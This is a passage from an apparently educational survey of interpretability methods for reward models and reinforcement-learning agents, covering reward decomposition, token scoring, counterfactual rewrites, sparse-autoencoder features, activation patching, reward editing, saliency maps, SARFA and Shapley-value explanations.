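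A chatbot converts the last hidden state into scores for all possible next tokens. A reward model instead multiplies it by a single weight vector w, called the reward head:

r = w · h + b,

where h is the final hidden state of the last token and b is a constant. Since h is the sum of everything the layers added to the starting state h₀, the score splits into one contribution from each part:

r = w · h₀ + Σ (w · attention output + w · MLP output) + b,

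with the sum running over the layers. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, builds all its tools on this formula.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. The starting state is (1, 0), the first layer adds (0, 1) and the second adds (1, −1). The final state is (2, 0), so the score is 4. The starting state contributes 2, the first layer −1 and the second layer 3, which also add up to 4.

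Real models rescale the final hidden state just before the reward head by a factor that depends on the whole state, so the split is exact only if we hold this factor at its value for the answer in question. The split also describes only one calculation. If an early layer had produced a different output, every later layer would have received a different input, and the formula does not show how their outputs would have changed.

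### Scoring every one-word answer

The least demanding method treats the reward model as a black box. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* asked ten open reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. The researchers then examined the highest-scoring (optimal) and lowest-scoring (pessimal) tokens. Because the search covers every token, it can reveal preferences that nobody thought to test.

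Two models from the same developer gave quite different lists. The one built on Gemma gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest scores went mainly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also placed some ordinary names for minority groups near the bottom. The researchers suspect that the models learned to penalise these names because the names appear often in the rejected answers of safety training data.

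To compare the models with people, the team used a website where visitors choose one item from a pair. It had recorded 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a model's order matched the visitors' about 65% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The visitors' favourite was "Universe", which had an average rank of 320 among the models.

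Some of this gap reflects who visits such a website. Differing tastes are a less convincing explanation for the gap on "Black people", which the visitors ranked at about 203 and the models ranked at 6,591 on average.

The scores also depended on how the question was worded. When it asked for the best thing, scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. The two rankings were not opposites, since many tokens scored badly on both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. The researchers point out that labellers usually pick the better answer rather than the worse one, which may leave a reward model less able to distinguish bad answers from terrible ones.

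The models tended to score common words higher than rare ones, which is odd for a measure of quality. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers controlled for this, the numbers were two, five and eight, so the bias is clearest for "worst".

Chatbots rarely answer in one word, so the researchers also searched for longer high-scoring answers. They used a method from jailbreaking research that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score and needs access to the model's weights. With the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored about 4.6 on its own and 9.0 between asterisks, which mark bold type. Many of the best longer answers were ungrammatical strings. A policy trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting point would be unlikely to write them,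 so answers with extreme scores are more reliable evidence of what a reward model responds to than of what a policy will do.

### Values from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could come from the language models the two reward models were built from, or from the later training on preferences. A follow-up by the same group, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced it to the original language models.

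The study used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. When the question asked for the worst thing, the differences reversed. Llama and Gemma themselves showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

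The researchers also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As with the implicit reward of a policy trained by DPO, the answer is a log ratio of probabilities. Write p for a token's probability under Gemma and q for its probability under Llama. The plain ratio log(q/p) is misleading here because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

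½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of only about 0.000003, while one that rises from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of 1.4 and a weighted score of 0.35. For "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models the researchers tried.

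They then trained their own reward models from both bases, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference. Even that did not close the gap between these models and ones built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. The controlled runs are much stronger evidence for inheritance than the correlations in the group's first paper, although they cover only small models and a single pair of values.

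A strange preference may therefore come from the base model rather than from mistakes in the labels. To help tell these causes apart, an overseer can score the same words with a reward model built on a different base model and trained on the same comparisons.

### Changing one quality of an answer

Word lists show a reward model's general leanings, but an overseer often wants to know why the model preferred one full answer to another. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) address this in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* by rewriting the answers and scoring them again, which still requires only the model's scores.

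The method starts with a prompt and two answers. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o finds the words in an answer that bear on one quality, such as harmlessness or clarity, and rewrites the answer around those words. It makes the preferred answer worse in that respect, or the rejected answer better. With 15 qualities and two answers, each comparison yields 30 rewrites. If a rewrite reverses the reward model's preference, it is called a counterfactual, and the quality probably mattered. A rewrite that leaves the preference unchanged is called a semifactual.

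In one comparison, a user asked about a phone number. One answer declined to give private information and the other tried to find the number's owner. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred the refusal. Any of five rewrites reversed the first model's preference, including ones that made the refusal less relevant or less assertive. Of the five rewrites that most influenced the second model, only those that changed sensitivity and informativeness reversed its preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference depended on privacy and the first's mostly on manner and helpfulness, a difference the original scores could not have shown.

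The method also passed a basic check. Only one of the three reward models in the study had been trained on a particular set of harmlessness comparisons, and it was the most sensitive to changes in harmlessness on that set. But this model also gave a good refusal to a question about betting on dog fights a higher score when the refusal was rewritten to be disrespectful. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference in two larger models.

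How often rewrites reverse a preference depends on the original gap between the two answers' scores as well as on the quality being changed. A rewrite that lowers the preferred answer's score by 2 reverses the preference if the gap was 1 but not if it was 3. An overseer should therefore record the change in score along with the reversals. Rewrites can also change more than intended, since a more informative answer is usually longer.

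Fixed templates give tighter control. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and left the rest nearly unchanged. When they added the phrase to the correct answer, the five reward models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one. For school maths problems, the researchers lengthened correct answers from about 171 words to 477 while keeping them correct. An older reward model scored the long versions higher, but several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes below a short wrong answer. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

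### Separate scores for named qualities

Developers can also build a reward model that reports its reasons in advance. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, gives each answer 19 scores for different objectives. A second component, the gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each score should count. The overall reward is

r(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉(x, y),

where the r's are the separate scores and the g's are the weights for prompt x.

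A simplified version might have two scores, correctness and style. Answer A gets 0.9 and 0.2, and answer B gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the gate gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and style 0.2, A wins by 0.76 to 0.58. With equal weights, B wins by 0.70 to 0.55. An overseer can see which scores decided the result, but has to check the gate as well as the scores.

A score labelled "correctness" may partly measure length or confidence, because a network can learn to use those to predict people's ratings of correctness. Jiang and colleagues also object that splitting a reward into parts does not explain why the model gave each part its value. Named scores do not prevent odd preferences either, since ArmoRM ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach* above everything else. To test the labels, researchers could change one quality at a time and check whether only the matching score changes.

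### Features in the hidden state

An overseer with access to the network's internal activity can look for qualities that nobody named in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. Because only a few are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal.

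Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this to safety in *SAFER*. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states three quarters of the way through the layers. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They trained it first on 100 million tokens of general text, then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data, because safety usually depends on a whole statement rather than a single word.

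To find the relevant features, they added up each feature's activity over all preferred answers (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻) and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average total activity of a feature. The constant keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read examples of the features with the largest positive or negative s and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 32 that received a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, human ratings matched GPT-4o's exactly more than 80% of the time.

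To test the selection, they used the 32 features to find the training comparisons that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, reversed their labels and trained a new reward model. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy after they reversed 5% of the labels.

| How the researchers chose the labels | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
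| By the gap in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By the safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 500 comparisons, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. The features also helped clean the data. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest safety scores raised accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one.

Shi and colleagues changed the training data in a way that damaged safety but not chat, which shows that the features pick out comparisons that matter for safety. But they didn't change the features themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the original reward model used those features to calculate its scores. A good safety classifier unrelated to the reward model might have found the same comparisons.

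The labels may also be inaccurate. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but the feature's s was +0.59, meaning it was more active in the preferred answers. The feature may respond to harmful topics in general, including in answers that refuse to engage with them.

### Swapping activity between two answers

An overseer can find which parts of a reward model produce a preference by calculating each part's contribution to the score with the formula at the start of this section. Nadaf did this for ArmoRM and for a single-score model from the developer Skywork, on about 695 pairs of answers per model. Both models have 32 layers and 8 billion parameters.

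Multiplying w by the hidden state after each layer shows where the preference appears. In the Skywork model, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happened earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way on average, and varied much more between pairs. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. The preference therefore seems to form in the final layers.

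Activation patching can check such a reading. The researcher runs the network on the preferred answer, but replaces the output of one part with what that part produced for the rejected answer. If the score changes a lot, the part matters. Nadaf did this for all 64 parts, one attention part and one MLP per layer, and compared their ranking by contribution with their ranking by the effect of patching. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated.

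| Type of preference | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The contributions did not predict the effects. Four of the six correlations were negative, including all three that were statistically significant. For helpfulness in the Skywork model, the largest contributions came from the MLPs in the last three layers, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but the largest effects came from the MLPs in the first two layers, at 30.3 and 11.5 points, followed by the first layer's attention part at 6.1.

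Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the study covers three pairs per model. One reason for the small number is that patching all the parts took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for computing the contributions. The results show that the two rankings can disagree badly, but not how often they do.

Nadaf attributes this to redundant paths in the network. If a late part changes, others can compensate, whereas everything downstream depends on the early layers. This can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because no later layers follow it. That MLP may also add nearly the same amount to both answers. If a part adds 5.6 points to the preferred answer and 5.5 to the rejected one, its contribution looks large, but swapping it changes the score by only about 0.1. The difference between the two contributions is therefore more useful for explaining a preference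 than the size of either.

The patching results are also suspect, because an effect of 30.3 points is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected answers in that category. The first layer mostly processes which words are present, so replacing its activity with another answer's probably produced a jumble unlike anything the later layers had received before. The effect would then show only that the network depends on its first layer to process the text, which is true whichever preference is being tested. A fairer test would swap activity between two answers of equal length that differ in one phrase. Nadaf's library can also flag swapped activity far outside the normal range.

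Another experiment in the study shows why the choice of intervention matters. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, added each to the Skywork model's hidden state and measured the change in score. The "agreement" direction had the largest effect, raising the score by about 1 point per unit. But when Nadaf compared ordinary answers with sycophantic versions, the model strongly penalised the sycophantic ones. This comparison used only two pairs, too few to be conclusive, but an overseer who saw only the effects of the directions would have concluded that the model rewards flattery. The directions for confidence and hedging, which are near opposites, both raised the score. They may share some other quality, such as polish.

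An attribution inside a reward model is therefore a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. The intervention must be capable of contradicting the attribution, and it should leave the network processing something close to normal text.

### Editing the reward and retraining a policy

A more demanding intervention is to remove a suspected preference from the reward model and see whether its scores, and a policy trained on them, change as predicted. The linear reward head makes the removal simple. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents, say, answer length, the edited head is

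w′ = w − (w · v) v.

Moving the hidden state along v then doesn't change the score. In the two-number example, suppose the first number tracks length, so v is (1, 0). The edit changes w from (2, −1) to (0, −1), and the score of the final state (2, 0) drops from 4 to 0. The score also loses anything else the first number represented, including real quality.

Fein and colleagues removed directions from the hidden state, which has the same effect on the score. This reduced biases about length, uncertainty and the position of an answer, but worked poorly for sycophancy and for preferences about the writing styles of particular language models. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) took its directions from pairs in which a reward model had preferred a deliberately flawed answer to a good one. Removing them raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by 21.1 percentage points across eight reward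 models. A slower alternative, *RewardExplainer* (2026), generates explanations of a reward model's biases, adds the suspect quality to worse answers and trains the model to keep preferring the better ones.

Before training policies, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, trained a sparse autoencoder in which particular features had to track named qualities such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Removing those features' dictionary directions from the reward head raised accuracy on three tests of bias by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Removing the directions in which the hidden state actually varied with each feature's activity raised it by 6.0 to 15.7 points. A feature can thus detect a quality well even if its dictionary direction is not the one through which that quality affects the score.

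For the policy test, they combined several of these edits in one 7-billion-parameter reward model. They trained two small language models on the original reward and on the edited one. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Average words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
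| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Training on the original reward made Qwen's answers 57 words longer, while training on the edited reward made them only 11 words longer. Both policies also became less sycophantic with the edited reward, and the judge rated their quality as about the same or better. This is direct evidence that the edits removed preferences that would otherwise have shaped the policy.

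The experiment used only one reward model, and the judge may have its own biases. The researchers also made several edits at once, so the experiment can't show which of them shortened the answers. To test a single explanation, an overseer could remove one direction, predict which quality of the policy's answers should change, and compare the result with the result of removing a random direction that changes the scores by the same amount.

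## Explaining an action or a value estimate

An overseer can ask why a policy chose a particular action, or why its critic expects a high return. The occlusion method that Michaud and colleagues used on reward networks, blurring one patch at a time, also works here. But a policy outputs a number for every action, while a reward model outputs only one, so the researcher has to choose how to combine the changes in several outputs into one brightness for each patch on the map. A poor choice produces maps that highlight things that don't affect the action.

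### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that played Atari games from the screen image. Each agent was one network with two outputs, an actor (the policy) and a critic. The actor gives every action a number called a logit, z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b),

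where the sum runs over all actions.

To test one location, the researchers mixed the current frame I with a blurred copy A of the same frame:

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A.

The mask M is largest at the chosen location and fades to 0 within a few pixels, so only a small patch becomes blurry. A grey square would also hide the patch, but it would add edges and colours that never appear in the game. If the patch contains the ball, the blur mainly makes the ball's position less certain.

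The saliency of the location for the policy is half the squared change in the logits, added up over the actions:

S_policy = ½ Σ (z_a − z′_a)².

For the critic, it is half the squared change in the value estimate:

S_critic = ½ (V − V′)².

The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction and drew the two maps over the game in different colours.

In Pong, the agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But while the agent was lining up the shot, the maps highlighted little except its own paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, the maps highlighted only the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent always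 behaves the same way.

In Space Invaders, the maps suggested that the agent aimed at individual aliens instead of firing at the group. An alien became salient for the actor first, and then for the critic just before the shot earned a reward. In Breakout, good players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The far left of the wall became salient for the critic within 20 frames and stayed salient for the next 70.

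The actor and the critic were often sensitive to different parts of the screen. In Breakout, the trained actor depended on the ball and paddle, and the critic on the upper left corner, where the tunnel would be. This makes sense because the next move depends on where the ball is now, while the return depends on how easily the agent can reach more bricks. An overseer who maps only the critic could therefore misjudge what guides the agent's moves.

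The maps also helped diagnose agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents were sensitive to the corridors but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned 0 instead of a penalty. In another test, the maps revealed agents that relied on hint pixels the researchers had planted in the image.

### Bright patches that change nothing

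Suppose an agent chooses between three actions, with logits of 2, 0 and 0. The table shows the effect of blurring two different patches.

| Blurred patch | Logits | Action probabilities | Saliency for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, 0 | 79%, 11%, 11% | |
| First patch | 1, 0.5, 0 | 51%, 31%, 19% | 0.625 |
| Second patch | 3, 1, 1 | 79%, 11%, 11% | 1.5 |

Blurring the first patch makes the agent much less likely to take its preferred action, and the score is ½ × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Blurring the second adds 1 to every logit, for a score of ½ × 3 = 1.5. The second patch is more than twice as bright on the map, but blurring it has no effect on what the agent does, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

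The score can also be tiny even when the action changes. If a blur moves the logits from (1, 0.9, 0) to (0.9, 1, 0), the score is only 0.01, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest logit switches from the first action to the second.

Potential shaping causes the same problem in reward models, and it can also do so in a network that outputs Q values. Adding shaping to the reward subtracts Φ(s) from the Q value of every action in state s, as it did in the grid from the first section. A map of all the Q values would highlight whatever the potential depends on, even though shaping doesn't change the agent's choices.

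For a critic, the shift in value is what needs explaining. But potential-based reward shaping also shifts the critic's estimate by −Φ(s), so an overseer should know whether the training reward included shaping before interpreting the critic's map.

### Isolating the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). The paper illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so older methods mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn also changes the policy, because it makes a different bishop move more attractive, although the pawn has nothing to do with the move Stockfish played.

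SARFA measures these two effects separately. It takes the softmax of the Q values and calculates how far the probability of the chosen action falls when a feature is removed:

Δp = P(chosen action, before) − P(chosen action, after).

If all Q values shift equally, Δp is 0. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, takes the softmax of the remaining Q values, and measures how much these probabilities changed with a KL divergence, D. It converts D to a number between 0 and 1 and combines the two parts with a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

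K = 1/(1 + D), S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

If we treat the logits in the table as Q values, the first patch has Δp = 0.28 and K = 0.97, so its score is 0.44. The second patch scores 0.

The correction for other actions is fairly weak. If the first patch had disturbed them enough to bring K down to 0.5, its score would still be 0.36. SARFA also depends on the scale of the reward. In the grid, an agent that always picks the higher Q value chooses the move worth 0.9 over the one worth 0.729. A softmax over these two values gives the better move a probability of only 54%, but multiplying every reward by 100 raises this to almost 100%. The agent acts as before, but its SARFA maps can look quite different.

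Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA matched the players' choices better than the older methods did, and the full formula worked better than Δp or K alone. The researchers also gave puzzles to forty weaker players, who solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's map and 41% with a map made by Greydanus and colleagues' method, apparently because that map highlighted the wrong things. These results show that SARFA finds the pieces people consider important, but the program may have relied on different ones.

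### Sharing credit between features

Removing one feature at a time fails when two features carry the same information. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction has an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to work out which way the car will turn, so hiding just one makes no difference, and both seem irrelevant.

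Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by hiding every possible combination of features. Let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are visible. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = average of [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)] over all orders of revealing the features,

where C contains the features revealed before i. The values always add up to the difference between seeing everything and seeing nothing.

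At the first junction, the probability of turning right is 1 if the arrow or the distance is visible. It is 0.5 if neither is, because the car turns right at one of its two junctions. Whichever feature is revealed first gets the whole increase of 0.5, and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.25.

The framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), extends a 2023 conference paper by the same researchers. It distinguishes three things to explain, each with its own definition of v(C):

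- Behaviour: the average probability of the action over all the states the agent visits that match the visible features, weighted by how often it visits them.
- Outcome: the actual expected return if the agent chooses its action from the visible features whenever it is in this state, and acts normally everywhere else.
- Prediction: the average value estimate over the matching states, weighted in the same way.

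In the example, the car receives a reward of −1 for each move and 10 for arriving. Both routes from the first junction are equally long, so the return there is 8 whichever way the car turns. At the second junction, the correct turn gives a return of 9, while the wrong turn takes the car off the map and gives a return of −1. The arrow and the distance get equal credit in every case, so the table shows the share that each one receives.

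| What is explained | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The first sign determines the turn but has no effect on the return. It does lower the prediction from an average of 8.5 to 8, because it shows that the car is still far away. At the second junction, guessing would give an average return of 4, so the sign is worth 5 in total.

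The difference between explaining an outcome and explaining a prediction is even clearer in noughts and crosses. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and every state has a value of 0. In one position, the agent has to block a line or lose. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block. Every square gets 0 credit for the prediction, because the predicted value is 0 whatever is on the board.

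Greydanus and colleagues' actor maps explain the agent's behaviour, and their critic maps explain its value predictions. An outcome explanation measures whether seeing a feature helps the agent earn more reward, which neither kind of map shows.

### Features that always go together

The car in the example follows only the arrow, yet SVERL gives the distance half the credit for the car's behaviour. It does so because it fills in a hidden feature using the states in which the agent sees the visible ones, and a distance of 10 miles always comes with a right arrow. Filling in hidden features independently of the visible ones would give the arrow the full 0.5 and the distance 0, but this requires evaluating the policy on signs that never occur, such as a left arrow with 10 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret.

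The first approach has a serious drawback for an overseer who suspects goal misgeneralization. If the goal is the only red object in every state the agent visits, the approach gives equal credit to being red and being the goal, whichever one the policy follows. To tell which one it follows, the overseer needs a situation that separates the two. A real environment with a red object that isn't the goal is better for this than an impossible input, because it shows behaviour that could actually occur.

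The amount of computation is another obstacle. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations to evaluate, which is 65,536 for a 4-by-4 Minesweeper board and far too many to evaluate for the pixels of a screen. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to estimate the Shapley values instead. One network takes a state with some features hidden and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Because its input lacks the hidden features, it learns the average over the states that match the visible ones, which is the v(C) that SVERL needs. A second network learns to predict the Shapley values themselves.

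In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. That still allows typical errors of up to 0.1, which would be large next to a value of 0.25. The method also ran on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but nobody can calculate the exact values for that version. Low training error there shows only that the second network's outputs are close to the first's.

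### Checking the map against the network

If a saliency map hardly changes when a trained network's weights are replaced with random ones, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran this test in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replacing the weights layer by layer from the output layer backwards. They compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games: black-square occlusion, Greydanus and colleagues' blur, SARFA, LIME and RISE. LIME and RISE hide many regions at once and estimate the importance of each from the results.

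Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized, even though that layer most directly affects the choice of action. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the weights. The scoring formula is therefore the cause, as the three-action example would suggest.

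Their other test measured whether the map's brightest pixels influence the agent. It starts with a fully hidden image and uncovers about 1% of the pixels at a time, brightest first. If the map is right, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly, which gives a high score. Huber and colleagues ran the test once for the advantage of that action and once for its Q value, which mostly reflects how good the state is. The table shows average scores for two games when the hidden pixels were black.

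| Method | Pac-Man, advantage | Pac-Man, Q value | Frostbite, advantage | Frostbite, Q value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-square occlusion | 1.23 | 3.08 | 0.59 | 5.65 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| SARFA | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 1.53 |
| Random map | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

SARFA best explained the choice of action, and occlusion best explained the value of the state. This fits what the researchers saw in the maps. The other methods regularly highlighted the score display, which helps predict a state's value, but none of the SARFA maps they examined did. The exception was Breakout, where versions of LIME did best on most measures.

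However, the results depended heavily on how the test hid the pixels. When it replaced them with random noise instead of black, a random map beat all five methods at explaining the action in two of the four games. Occlusion with grey squares and SARFA with a blur did much better on the noise version, but little better than a random map when the hidden pixels were black. A saliency map therefore shows sensitivity to one kind of change, and an overseer should repeat it with another kind before relying on the regions it highlights.

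### Checking the story told about the map

Even an accurate saliency map needs interpretation, and researchers have rarely tested their interpretations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three were accompanied by further experiments. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the untested claims, including those about the Pong routine and aiming in Space Invaders. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

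Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state in each claim which object is salient, what learned representation makes it salient to the agent, and what behaviour results. Researchers can then change the object and see whether the prediction holds. Atrey and colleagues did this in ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. Unlike blurring the image, editing the state produces a screen drawn by the game's own rules.

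They first tested the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that were true in general, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright patch on the saliency map with it. Instead, the patch became fainter when the tunnel moved left and brighter when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not mirror the map either. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so the agent had not learned a general idea of a tunnel. However, this experiment compared only maps. Recording where the agent sends the ball would be a more direct test.

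They did measure performance in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in each case, usually because it died earlier, and the random and reset scores reduced its reward the most. The agent depended on the display, as the saliency map suggested. But the display's saliency stayed nearly the same throughout, so the map did not show which changes would hurt the agent's performance.

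Their last claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because these looked more salient. In 1,000 recorded frames, salience measured with Greydanus and colleagues' blur was weakly correlated with distance, at between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The relationship in the recordings probably came from something else that varied with distance, such as where the player was in the maze.

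### Saliency over the course of training

A single saliency map of a trained agent also can't show whether an object is bright because of what the agent learned or because the object is large and has sharp edges. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used the same 50 or so images throughout training. Since the images never change, any change in saliency must come from the network's weights. They added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and tracked each object's share of the total, which they call attention. Their main method divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer, working backwards. They repeated the key results with gradients and blurring.

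The Breakout experiment compared four training algorithms, with ten agents for each. A2C and PPO train a policy together with a critic, while DQN and QR-DQN learn the value of each action and take the one with the highest value. At first, all the agents shifted focus from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle, before their results improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20% in the A2C and PPO agents.

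The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks affected none of them. QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO on the normal game, so this weakness did not show in the scores. The test shows that DQN and QR-DQN depended on the bricks' colour, but not what they used it for. They may have relied on it partly to predict future reward, because the values DQN learns combine how good the state is with how good each action is.

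In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, agents kept giving the unrewarded ball some attention. In trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both, it sometimes chose the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

Another experiment is less conclusive. Agents trained to press one of four fixed buttons with a simulated arm relied mostly on their sense of the arm's joints and muscles. Agents trained with buttons that moved around paid more attention to the buttons. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had overfitted to the fixed positions. That is plausible, but the two groups trained on different tasks. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would be a stronger test.

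### Testing the Pong claim

Greydanus and colleagues' claim about Pong matters because an agent that plays a fixed routine would probably fail against a new opponent. To test the claim, an overseer first has to choose which output to explain. The claim is about how the agent positions its paddle, so the right output is the probability of the chosen move. Explaining the critic's estimate would instead show what affects the predicted return, and explaining a sum over all the logits could highlight patches that don't affect the move.

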